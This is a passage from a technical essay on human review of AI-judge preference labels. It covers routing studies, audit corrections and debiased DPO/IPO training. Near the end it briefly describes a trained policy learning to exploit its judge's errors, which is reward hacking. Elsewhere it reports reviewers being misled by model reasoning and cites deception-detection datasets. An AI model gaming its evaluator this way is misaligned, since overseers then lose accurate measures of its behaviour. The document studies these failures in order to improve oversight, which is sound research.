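| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse |
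| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Worse |
| A case for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quotes significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Reviewers who saw quotes, reasoning and verdicts averaged 69.8%. They scored 86% on the 60.5% of sentences that the model got right, which implies about 45% on the rest. Unaided reviewers scored 61.5% on the sentences the model got wrong. Compared with unaided reviewers, those who saw all three scored about 15 points higher where the model was right and about 16 points lower where it was wrong.

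Reviewers over-relied on the model, accepting wrong judgments that they would more often have avoided on their own. The experiment doesn't establish why a verdict did more harm when reasons or a confidence score came with it. A plausible explanation is that an argument or a percentage gives reviewers more cause to abandon their own view than a bare verdict does. Routing increases the risk because it selects the items on which the model is least reliable. Here, the model's arguments led to the wrong verdict about 40% of the time.

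Reviewers who see quotes can draw their own conclusions, so if the model finds the right passage but misreads it, they can still read it correctly. Reviewers with search results and quotes took much longer than unaided ones, perhaps because they were opening the linked pages.

Warnings and bonuses did not solve the problem. The display included several warnings that the model's output could be misleading. In a separate test, reviewers who reached 80% accuracy received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On the sentences that the model got wrong, the bonus raised unaided reviewers' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But reviewers who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided reviewers offered the same bonus.

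Showing reviewers a case for each verdict, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance but did not help them when the model was right. Reviewers may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other version. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate in general.

Written critiques are an older form of help. CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, pointed out bugs in code written by language models. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off in its critiques between finding more problems and avoiding invented ones. CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but comparing the team with the model alone is still right, because a team shows complementarity only if it outperforms both the unaided person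 and the model.

### Why the help stopped working

Seeing quotes no longer helped reviewers once they had more practice at fact-checking. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences. Search results and quotes now made no significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

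Quotes probably help beginners by showing them passages they would not have found. Experienced reviewers can find those passages themselves, so the quotes help them less and can still mislead them. People who did badly or lost interest may also have dropped out, which would raise the average without anyone improving.

Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with practised, unaided reviewers and 90.5% with quotes. Practice may also have contributed to the earlier 91.3%, because that round was open to previous participants. Individual reviewers in that round scored 75.1% on the 280 sentences when they could see quotes, barely more than the 74.1% that practised reviewers later scored without them.

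### Routing on other kinds of task

Rishub Jain, the first author of the fact-checking study, also led two broader studies. One of them, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested routing on reasoning puzzles, science questions, web research, long documents and deception. It used GPT-5 mini and again recruited people from Prolific. On 952 test questions, the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%.

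The researchers used separate questions to set confidence thresholds and compared several routing rules. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or four questions. Three of the four came from FACTS Search, a set of questions that people can answer by searching the web. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result doesn't show whether routing helped.

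People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Because the model's accuracy was 19 points higher, the model must have been right and people wrong on about 28%. Replacing the model's answer with a person's on a randomly chosen question was therefore about three times as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Shi and colleagues tested routing under much more favorable conditions, with people and models almost equally accurate and more to gain from combining them. They tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and pair of sources, using both Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each combination they took whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which biases the result upward. The average was still 0.3 points below the better single source.

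This average includes a few modest successes. Sonnet alone scored 67.0% across all 3,163 test questions, weighted equally. A rule that used either Sonnet's repeated answers or the three people's answers, whichever agreed more among themselves, scored 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the possible gain.

Shi and colleagues also tried more elaborate signals, training probes and other confidence estimators on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. None routed questions well enough to consistently beat the better single source across the data sets, even though people were a more useful second source than another model. On the test questions, a perfect router between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, while a perfect router between either model and people would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%.

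### Why routing worked better for fact checks

The most important difference is how well people did on the items the model was unsure about. In the fact-checking study, people beat the model by almost 11 points on those items. But on the 122 test questions where GPT-5 mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues found that human majorities were right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. The questions that the model was unsure about were hard for people too. A developer can check for this before building a router by having people label a sample of the judge's least confident pairs.

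Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues used a model built for one task and ran it dozens of times per sentence, and its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, wrong answers were as likely as right ones to have high confidence. In Shi and colleagues' study, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but these figures don't show whether people would do better.

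Calibration doesn't fix this. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 65% and is right on 65% of them. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because every answer has the same score, the scores can't be used to choose which answers to send to human reviewers. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the scores made them match average accuracy much better across the whole collection, but large mismatches remained within individual data sets.

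The type of task probably matters too. A person with a search engine can look up a fact that a model has wrong, and routing also did best on fact-finding in the broader studies. On Shi and colleagues' FACTS questions, combining Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. Gemini already scored 89.2%, which left less for people to correct, and the best rule added only 0.4 points.

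The two broader studies set their thresholds on one group of questions and tested them on another, while Jain and colleagues used the same sentences for both. This may explain a little of the difference, but not why humans did better on uncertain sentences.

### Errors that people caught

The disagreements between people and models followed a pattern. In Xu and colleagues' study, people did well on web questions that needed a single search, while the model was better at chaining several facts together. On two collections of deception cases, people detected social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the model detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

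Shi and colleagues counted disagreements between unaided human committees and Sonnet on several kinds of question.

| Question | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe task for a household robot | 48 | 2 |
| Safe task for a household robot | 1 | 15 |
| Honest report by a trading agent | 31 | 2 |
| Deceptive report by a trading agent | 0 | 4 |
| Cultural question, Sonnet marked several answers true | 96 | 23 |
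| Cultural question, Sonnet marked one answer true | 20 | 133 |

Much of this seems to come from people and Sonnet applying different thresholds. People refused robot tasks more readily than Sonnet, so they caught unsafe tasks that it accepted but also refused some safe ones. Sonnet called trading reports deceptive more readily than people, who corrected the resulting false alarms. On the cultural questions, usually only one proposed answer was true, and people were good at correcting Sonnet when it accepted too many.

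These patterns suggest choosing which answers people review by the model's verdict instead of its confidence. When Sonnet accepted a robot task and people refused it, the people were right 48 times and wrong 15 times. Sending all of Sonnet's acceptances to people would have corrected 33 more errors than it introduced. But this estimate uses the same answers that suggested the rule, and nobody has tested the rule on new ones. The pattern also varies by model. On safe robot tasks, people and Gemini were right about equally often when they disagreed.

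An attempt to apply such patterns from one study in another did not improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues gave a language model written rules based on Xu and colleagues' findings and asked it to decide, from the question alone, whether a person or a model should answer. Across eight data sets, accuracy averaged 1.1 points lower than with the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Confidence rules missed many of the errors that people were best at catching. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right, so a rule based on disagreement among its answers kept the error. Different routing methods also tended to miss the same cases. On three safety and deception data sets, consistency-based routing and two versions of the written rules all missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3 to 4% on the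 other five data sets.

### When reviewers see the model's answer

Shi and colleagues also had people answer the questions with help from a model. In one version, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with short rationales. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from just picking the answer it was most confident in. In another version, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

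With Sonnet's candidates, overall human accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the questions that Sonnet got right when working alone, it rose by 7.3 points. On those that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The two effects nearly cancel:

65.3% × 7.3 = 4.8 points gained

34.7% × (36.7 − 20.6) = 5.6 points lost.

The opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7.1%, because people repeated more of Sonnet's mistakes. Gemini's help raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that reviewers had become worse at correcting Gemini.

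Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On one deception data set, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that people given two suggestions from GPT-5 mini settled on the first and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Xu's team did not find that help made people worse at correcting the model.

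Breaking a task into parts can leave reviewers with little to do or focus them on the wrong question. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly approved its work. In Xu and colleagues' version, the method helped with web searches and long documents but got none of the 17 deception cases right. The model broke down the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and did not check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

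The size of the accuracy drop in Shi and colleagues' study is uncertain because they collected the aided and unaided answers in separate rounds and had no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed. Their assistants also worked without web search, which probably explains why Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy on the FACTS questions by 26.3 points. Still, Jain and colleagues found the same pattern of over-reliance in separate groups of reviewers working at the same time.

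### From reference answers to preference labels

All three studies used tasks with reference answers, so we can only infer that their results apply to preference labels. That inference is strongest for pairs in which one response contains a factual error or breaks an explicit instruction, because the reviewer has something to check, much as in fact-checking. In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, the reviewer has no fact to look up, and a quote from a website would not settle whether sympathy or brevity is better.

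One data set in Shi and colleagues' study, Attune, does contain preferences. It has 800 pairs of assistant replies, and the reference answer for each pair is the choice made by the person in the original conversation. On the 412 test pairs, human committees matched that choice 46.1% of the time, Gemini 48.8% and Sonnet 53.4%. These scores are close to guessing, probably in part because the committees didn't see the earlier conversation. A perfect router, which is correct whenever either the committee or Sonnet is, would have reached 70.4%, but with two independent coin tosses it would reach 75% on average. Its gain over Sonnet alone is therefore no evidence that people could correct the model.

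One example shows how missing context can affect reviewers' choices. A user asked whether studies had found that music had bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but reply A ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while reply B had a generic opening and conclusion. The original user preferred A, as did all three unaided reviewers. Sonnet's rationale described the movie question as out of place, and all three reviewers who saw its suggestions chose B. Gemini's prefilled answers also led all three of its reviewers to choose B. The shift to B fits the pattern of over-reliance, but B was a reasonable choice for reviewers who couldn't see the earlier conversation.

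For preferences, the opportunity and risk of human review also depend on whose choice counts as right. If the reference is the majority view of a large group, a single reviewer from that group will sometimes disagree with it. If an AI judge matches the majority on 85% of pairs and the reviewer on 80%, replacing the judge's labels with the reviewer's would lower accuracy, unless routing selected pairs where the reviewer is more likely than the judge to match the majority. If the developer wants the view of a particular user or community, a reviewer from outside it may have no advantage over the judge.

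Reviewers may also share a judge's preference for longer responses, so a hurried reviewer may agree when the judge picks a long, polished response over a better one. None of the three studies measured this.

### Designing the review step

The findings suggest several rules for reviewing AI-generated preference labels. The table's right-hand column shows what the studies tested, always on tasks other than reviewing preference labels, and what is still a proposal.

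| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Check that people beat the judge on the kinds of pair they will review | Follows from the arithmetic of routing |
| Have people judge without seeing the model's label | Tested; they corrected more of the model's errors than people who saw its answers or reasoning |
| If reviewers need help, show sources without a verdict | Tested on fact checks; it helped beginners but not practised reviewers |
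| Use several reviewers for difficult items | Tested; majorities were usually more accurate than individuals |
| Ask for a judgment first, then show the model's label | Not tested in these studies |
| Include known judge errors among the items for review | Not tested in these studies |

Many review tools show the judge's label and ask the reviewer to confirm or replace it. The evidence counts against this design, particularly if the tool also displays the judge's reasoning. Skywork's annotation protocol has a similar weakness because, for objective pairs, annotators often start with a model's verdict. Their labels were useful for training, but a developer can't assume they are independent of the model.

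It is easy to have reviewers judge a pair before they see the AI judge's label. Suppose the judge has labelled response B as better in the presentation pair. The reviewer sees only the prompt and the two responses, and chooses A. The tool records that choice and sends the pair to another reviewer, who also doesn't see the judge's label. People read the judge's reasons only after both reviews, if at all. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that making people decide before they saw a model's advice could reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues suggest the method for future tests. Judging first need not slow reviewers down much, since participants in the fact-checking study took longer with every form of help than they did unaided.

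To test the review step, a developer can take pairs with reliable gold labels, select some that the judge got wrong and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers correct 60 out of 100 such errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The developer also needs to include pairs that the judge got right, to measure how often reviewers change a correct label to a wrong one. Both rates can change as reviewers gain experience or the developer replaces the judge, so the developer needs to repeat the test during the project.

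## Correcting for errors in labels no person has checked

Reviewers can correct only the labels they see, so many errors may remain in the rest. A random audit can estimate how far those errors distort a total, and the developer can subtract that estimate without knowing which unchecked labels are wrong. The same correction works for a reported win rate and, with more assumptions, for a training loss.

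### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose a judge gives the wrong label on a random fraction e of the pairs. If people prefer response A in a share P of the pairs, the judge picks A in a share

e + (1 − 2e) × P.

With an error rate e of 20%, a true share of 80% becomes 68%, and a true share of 55% becomes 53%. Every share moves towards 50% but none crosses it, so A still wins whenever people prefer it. But noise weakens the signal, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to find the winner as reliably as with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many when e is 20% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

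Systematic bias means the errors favor one option over the other. Suppose the judge picks A on 87% of the pairs where people prefer A, but also on 29% of the pairs where people prefer B. If people prefer A in only 45% of all pairs, the judge still picks it in about 55%. With 10,000 labels, the standard error (typical sampling error) of that figure is 0.5 percentage points. A million labels reduce the standard error to 0.05 points but leave the figure at about 55%, so the extra data only make the wrong winner look more certain.

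The same labelling errors can matter for one use and not for another. If a judge favours long responses and two models write equally long ones, the errors largely cancel in the models' win rate, but a reward model trained on those labels still learns to favour length.

A known bias can do less harm than noise. In the statistical model that *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a developer who knows its accuracy can reverse its verdicts. A judge that is right half the time provides no information. Developers need human labels to measure a judge's accuracy.

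### Correcting a win rate with an audit sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. The judge compares 10,000 pairs of responses, where A is from the new model and B is from the old one, and prefers A in 62% of them. People then label a random 500 of these pairs without seeing the judge's choices.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
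|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 240 | 35 | 275 |
| People prefer B | 65 | 160 | 225 |
| Total | 305 | 195 | 500 |

On the audited pairs, people prefer A in 55% and the judge in 61%, so the judge overstates A's share by 6 points. Because the audit is random, the overstatement should be about the same across the whole data set:

corrected share = judge's share on all pairs + (people's share − judge's share on audited pairs)

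= 62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%.

This is called the prediction-powered estimate. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. A poor judge widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it.

The gain in precision can be small. On each audited pair, the difference between the human label and the judge's is −1, 0 or +1. The two disagree on 100 of the 500 pairs, or 20%, so the variance of the difference is 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196. The judge's share of 62% adds a little sampling error of its own:

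standard error = √(0.196/500 + 0.236/10,000) = about 2.0 points.

The 500 human labels alone give 55%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 10,000 judge labels therefore improve precision only about as much as 95 more human labels would. If the judge and people disagreed on 30% of the pairs, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

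*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected share = people's share on audited pairs + λ × (judge's share on all pairs − judge's share on audited pairs).

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with people's. Here it is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 55.6% with a standard error of 1.8 points. Combining the judge's labels with the 500 human ones at this weight is about as precise as using 750 human labels alone.

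The audit labels need to be separate from any gold labels that guided the judge. A judge will probably match people more often on pairs that were in its prompt or that trained its probe, so an audit of those pairs would make the correction too small. The developer can set some gold labels aside for the audit, but this leaves fewer to guide the judge. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) developed a way to use one small labelled set for both purposes and found it consistently more powerful than splitting the set.

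### The sensitivity-and-specificity correction

Epidemiologists have long used another correction, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. If "people prefer A" plays the part of the disease, the judge's sensitivity in the audit is 240/275 = 87.3% and its specificity is 160/225 = 71.1%. The judge's share of A labels combines correct choices of A with false ones:

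judge's share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.620 + 0.711 − 1) / (0.873 + 0.711 − 1) = 56.7%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for reported judge scores because it still works when the true share changes after the audit. Suppose people prefer A in 70% of the next batch, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge then picks A in 69.8% of the pairs. The formula corrects this to 70%, but subtracting the old 6 points gives 63.8%.

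In the worked example, however, the corrected figure is less precise than the human labels alone, with a standard error of about 3.1 points compared with 2.2. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small J magnifies every sampling error. The judge must be right on more than about 85% of pairs for the corrected figure to be more precise than the human labels alone, even when people split evenly between A and B and the judge is equally accurate on both.

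Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' responses. None was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, the correction still reduced bias, bringing the estimated win rates of all six models tested closer to the true rates. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

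*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse to adjust a pass mark. Suppose a developer will accept a model that fails on at most 10% of prompts, and the judge flags 90% of real failures but also 20% of good responses. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.20 + (0.90 − 0.20) × 0.10 = 27% of responses, so the pass mark for the share flagged is 27%.

### How many human labels a judge can save

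Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any unbiased correction of this kind can gain. However many labels the judge makes, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the worked example, ρ is about 0.60, so the 500 human labels can do the work of at most 775.

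Their main result is that a judge weaker than the model it assesses can at most double the effective number of human labels. This holds when the judge's labels are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, because ρ² is then at most 0.5. For example, if a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's labels are right for 85% of those answers, a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

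The result holds for yes-or-no scores and a uniformly random sample of human labels, when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, the judge can make fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. Sampling separately within different kinds of prompt may also help, although Dorner and colleagues rarely found that it saved more than a factor of two.

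In their experiments, the possible gain was usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses, GPT-4's gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain on MMLU and brought it slightly above two in one more case.

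The factor-two theorem often doesn't apply to preference comparisons, because win rates tend to be near 50% and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that, but the general limit still applies. The following values assume that people split evenly and that the judge errs equally in both directions, so ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

| Judge's agreement with audit labels | Largest possible gain |
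|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 1.6 times |
| 85% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 5.3 times |

Disagreement among people limits how far down this table a judge can get. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, even a judge that always gave the majority's choice would match a single labeller on at most 84% of pairs, so it could not quite double the value of the human labels. Having several people label each pair raises this limit but costs more.

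A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any savings. Suppose people approve 95% of a model's responses, and a judge approves a random 95%. They agree on about 90% of responses, but their labels are uncorrelated, so the judge's labels don't improve the estimate.

These limits apply to measuring an average. They don't limit how useful a judge's labels can be in training, where a model can generalise from one pair to similar ones.

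### Order effects and rankings in DIAL

A developer comparing many models may have several AI judges but only a few human votes. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removes each judge's preference for the answer in the first or second position, then combines the judges' verdicts with the human votes to rank the models.

For each judge, DIAL estimates a score s for every model and a single order effect b. The log-odds that the judge prefers model i to model j are

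s_i − s_j + b if i's response comes first

s_i − s_j − b if it comes second.

For the user panicking about a presentation, the illustrative judge gave response A a probability of 0.70 when it came first and 0.40 when it came second. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Their midpoint, 0.22, is the preference for A, and half the distance between them, 0.63, is the order effect. The midpoint converts to a probability of 0.555, almost the same as the 0.55 from simple averaging. The methods differ more when the preference is strong. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.60 average to 0.79, while the midpoint of their log-odds gives 0.90.

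Because b is the same for all of a judge's comparisons, DIAL can also correct pairs judged in only one order. The correction fails if every comparison pairs one of two new models with one of two old ones and shows the new model first.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a similar correction with a Llama judge and 120 comparisons. Modelling the order bias raised the share of top-ranked items found from 0.50 to 0.61. Adding a better method for choosing comparisons raised it to 0.82, but that method without the bias correction reached only 0.51.

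DIAL then turns the corrected scores into an estimate of people's preferences:

1. It finds the consensus in the judges' scores and, if the developer wishes, the main ways in which the judges differ.

2. It assumes that people's scores follow this consensus, possibly on a different scale. For 20 models, the human votes then have to determine one number instead of 19.

3. It fits the human and judge comparisons together by minimising

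human loss + λ × judge loss.

With λ at zero, the ranking depends on people alone. As λ becomes very large, the judges determine the consensus and people only set its scale. DIAL tries several values of λ, estimates how well each fit would predict a human vote left out of it, and keeps the value that predicts best.

The best weight changes with the number of human votes. With n votes on 20 models, the expected loss from sampling error is about 19/(2n) for human votes alone and 1/(2n) for the consensus. The consensus also has a fixed loss if it doesn't match what people prefer. If that fixed loss is 0.01, the consensus is better up to about 900 votes, and human votes alone are better beyond that.

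Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. When they showed most pairs in only one order, DIAL's accuracy stayed stable, while pooling the judgments without correcting for order was much less accurate. On Chatbot Arena, DIAL's ranking was close to the human ranking even with few human votes. Ranking from human votes alone required 800 votes to produce finite scores in every test. AtC, a simpler recent method, closely matched DIAL once it had 800 human votes and was slightly better with 3,200.

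DIAL scores models, so it does not identify which individual labels are wrong. It also assumes one set of human preferences, and the calibration failed for some subgroups.

### Building the correction into training

A training loss is an average over pairs, so the audit can correct it too. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use this idea in debiased DPO. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair. The developer computes it for the judge's labels on the large data set, then computes it twice on each human-labelled pair, once with the judge's label and once with the human one:

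corrected loss = average of L(judge's label) on the large set − average of w × [L(judge's label) − L(human label)] on the human-labelled set.

Where the two labels agree, the bracket is zero. Suppose the judge chose B for the presentation pair, people chose A, and the policy favours A by a margin of 0.4, measured by the difference inside the DPO loss. The loss is 0.91 with the judge's label and 0.51 with the human one, so the bracket is 0.40. Whenever the labels disagree, the bracket equals the policy's margin for the human choice, and subtracting it makes training push the policy towards that choice. If the judge's errors mostly favour long, weak responses, this push makes such responses less probable on other prompts too.

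The ordinary DPO loss levels off once the policy clearly favours the labelled response, but the subtracted correction keeps growing with the margin. A flexible model could therefore lower the total loss by continuing to widen the margin on a few human-labelled pairs. This cannot happen under the theory's assumptions that rewards are bounded and that the set of possible policies is not too complex.

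The weight w is needed when the human-labelled responses come from a different model than the large data set. It is the probability of the two responses under the model that wrote the large set, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. For example, w is 4 if each response is twice as probable under the large set's model, and 1 if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the large set.

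Debiased DPO also relies on three further assumptions:

- Human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward that the policy can represent.
- The human-labelled set covers the kinds of response in the large set.
- The judge rarely disagrees with people.

The last one is difficult for preferences, where even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would often disagree with individual labels.

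Under these assumptions, Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in w),

where N is the number of judge-labelled pairs, n the number of human-labelled ones, v the complexity of the set of policies, and d the disagreement rate. With d at 20%, 500 human labels count in the second term like 2,500. The proof leaves the constants open, so it cannot tell a developer how many labels to buy.

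Debiased IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of the model it started from, and repeats four steps during training:

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt, and the starting model writes two.

2. The judge estimates how often the policy's response is better.

3. The developer estimates the judge's bias from the human-labelled pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write, and subtracts it.

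4. Training changes the policy to raise the corrected figure, minus the usual penalty for drift.

Good knowledge of how the human-labelled responses arose can offset error in the judge's preference estimates, because the main remaining error is the product of the judge's error and the error in that knowledge. Xia and colleagues also prove that the estimate reaches the best possible precision, but only if the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, which doesn't happen if the judge has a lasting bias.

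### What the training experiments tested

Most of the experiments used random noise, although the paper calls the labels biased. Xia and colleagues started with complete sets of reference labels, reversed a random 40% of them to imitate a judge, and restored the reference labels on a random fifth of the pairs. They trained models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives DPO win rates, at a temperature of 0.1 for every task except sentiment.

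| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a real weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly beat treating all the labels as equally reliable. But the main comparison didn't include a model trained only on the correct fifth of the labels, which a developer would also have. At 40% random noise, a label carries about 4% as much information as a clean one when a pair is close. By that estimate, the noisy four-fifths of the data held about 3% as much information as a full clean set, compared with 20% for the clean fifth. Most of the gain could therefore have come from giving the clean labels more influence.

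The last row is a better test of bias because the judge's labels came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A larger Qwen model provided labels in place of people and also chose the winners. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. Only the DPO experiments on summaries and the first dialogue row used human labels.

In the tests of debiased IPO, models supplied all the "human" labels. Its win rate on film reviews was 87.4%, against 79.9% for ordinary IPO trained on the mixed labels and 96.4% for IPO trained on all reference labels. On summaries it scored 71.7%, slightly below the 73.1% of a simpler version of IPO with no bias correction. A variant that gave the "human" labels extra weight reached 77.6%.

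### When the audit misleads

All these corrections fail if the judge errs differently on the audited pairs than on the rest. Suppose half of the 10,000 pairs are chat and half are code, and the judge overstates A's share by 2 points on chat and 10 on code. The right correction is 6 points, but an audit of chat alone gives 2, so the developer reports 60% instead of 56%. Discarding pairs that annotators cannot decide, as Skywork does, would have a similar effect, because the audit would leave out the hardest cases.

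An audit can still concentrate on suspicious pairs, using the same weighting as targeted review. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which is about checking model updates, adds that the developer must decide whether to buy a label before seeing it. Under that rule, a bad judge can waste the budget without invalidating the result.

An audit cannot reveal a bias that the auditors share with the judge. Suppose careful readers would split evenly between A and B, but hurried auditors prefer A in 55% of pairs because its responses look more polished. The corrected figure is still 56%, with a 95% interval of roughly 52 to 60%, which excludes the careful readers' 50%. Auditing more pairs in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth, and Xia and colleagues take human labels as the target. To look for a shared bias,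 a developer could have slower or more expert reviewers relabel part of the audit.

Showing auditors the judge's labels can create such a bias. If auditors accepted the judge's choice on half of the 100 disagreements, evenly in both directions, the measured overstatement would fall from 6 points to 3, and the corrected share would rise to 59%.

Training can also make the correction outdated because it changes the responses. Suppose the audit found a 6-point overstatement, but the policy has since learned to write responses that exploit the judge's errors, and the overstatement is now 15 points. If people prefer the new responses in 60% of pairs, the judge reports 75%, and the old correction lowers that only to 69%.

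Debiased IPO recalculates the weights at every step to keep up with the changing policy, but this works only while the human-labelled responses resemble the policy's new ones. If the policy makes each of 100 tokens in a human-labelled response 5% more probable than the model that wrote it did, the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable. A few human labels then dominate the correction. Capping the weights keeps training stable but reintroduces some of the judge's bias. Weighting also cannot correct for a kind of response that is absent from the human-labelled set.

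The sensitivity-and-specificity correction can also fail when the responses change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, on which Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared audit widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so one pair of error rates could not describe both.

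Separate audits with *PPI++* put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises developers to measure J separately for each model and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models. J can also change as a policy is trained, so the safest course is a new audit of the policy's current responses. At Lambert's price of $1 or more per label, each new audit of 500 pairs costs at least $500.

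## Training on the mixed labels and checking the result

The developer has to decide how much weight to give the human labels and the judge's labels in training. The choice matters most where the two sources disagree. Even accurate labels don't guarantee a good model, because training leads the policy to write responses unlike the labelled ones.

### Combining the two sources

The simplest method is to pool all the labels in one data set. When the sources disagree, the reward model then mostly learns the preferences of the source with more labels. Suppose the data contain 1,050 pairs like the presentation example, each with a sympathetic reply and a brisk one. The judge labelled 1,000 of them and chose the sympathetic reply in 30%. People labelled the other 50 and chose it in 80%. The sympathetic reply is preferred in (300 + 40) / 1,050 = 32% of the pooled labels, so the reward model learns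 to favour brisk replies.

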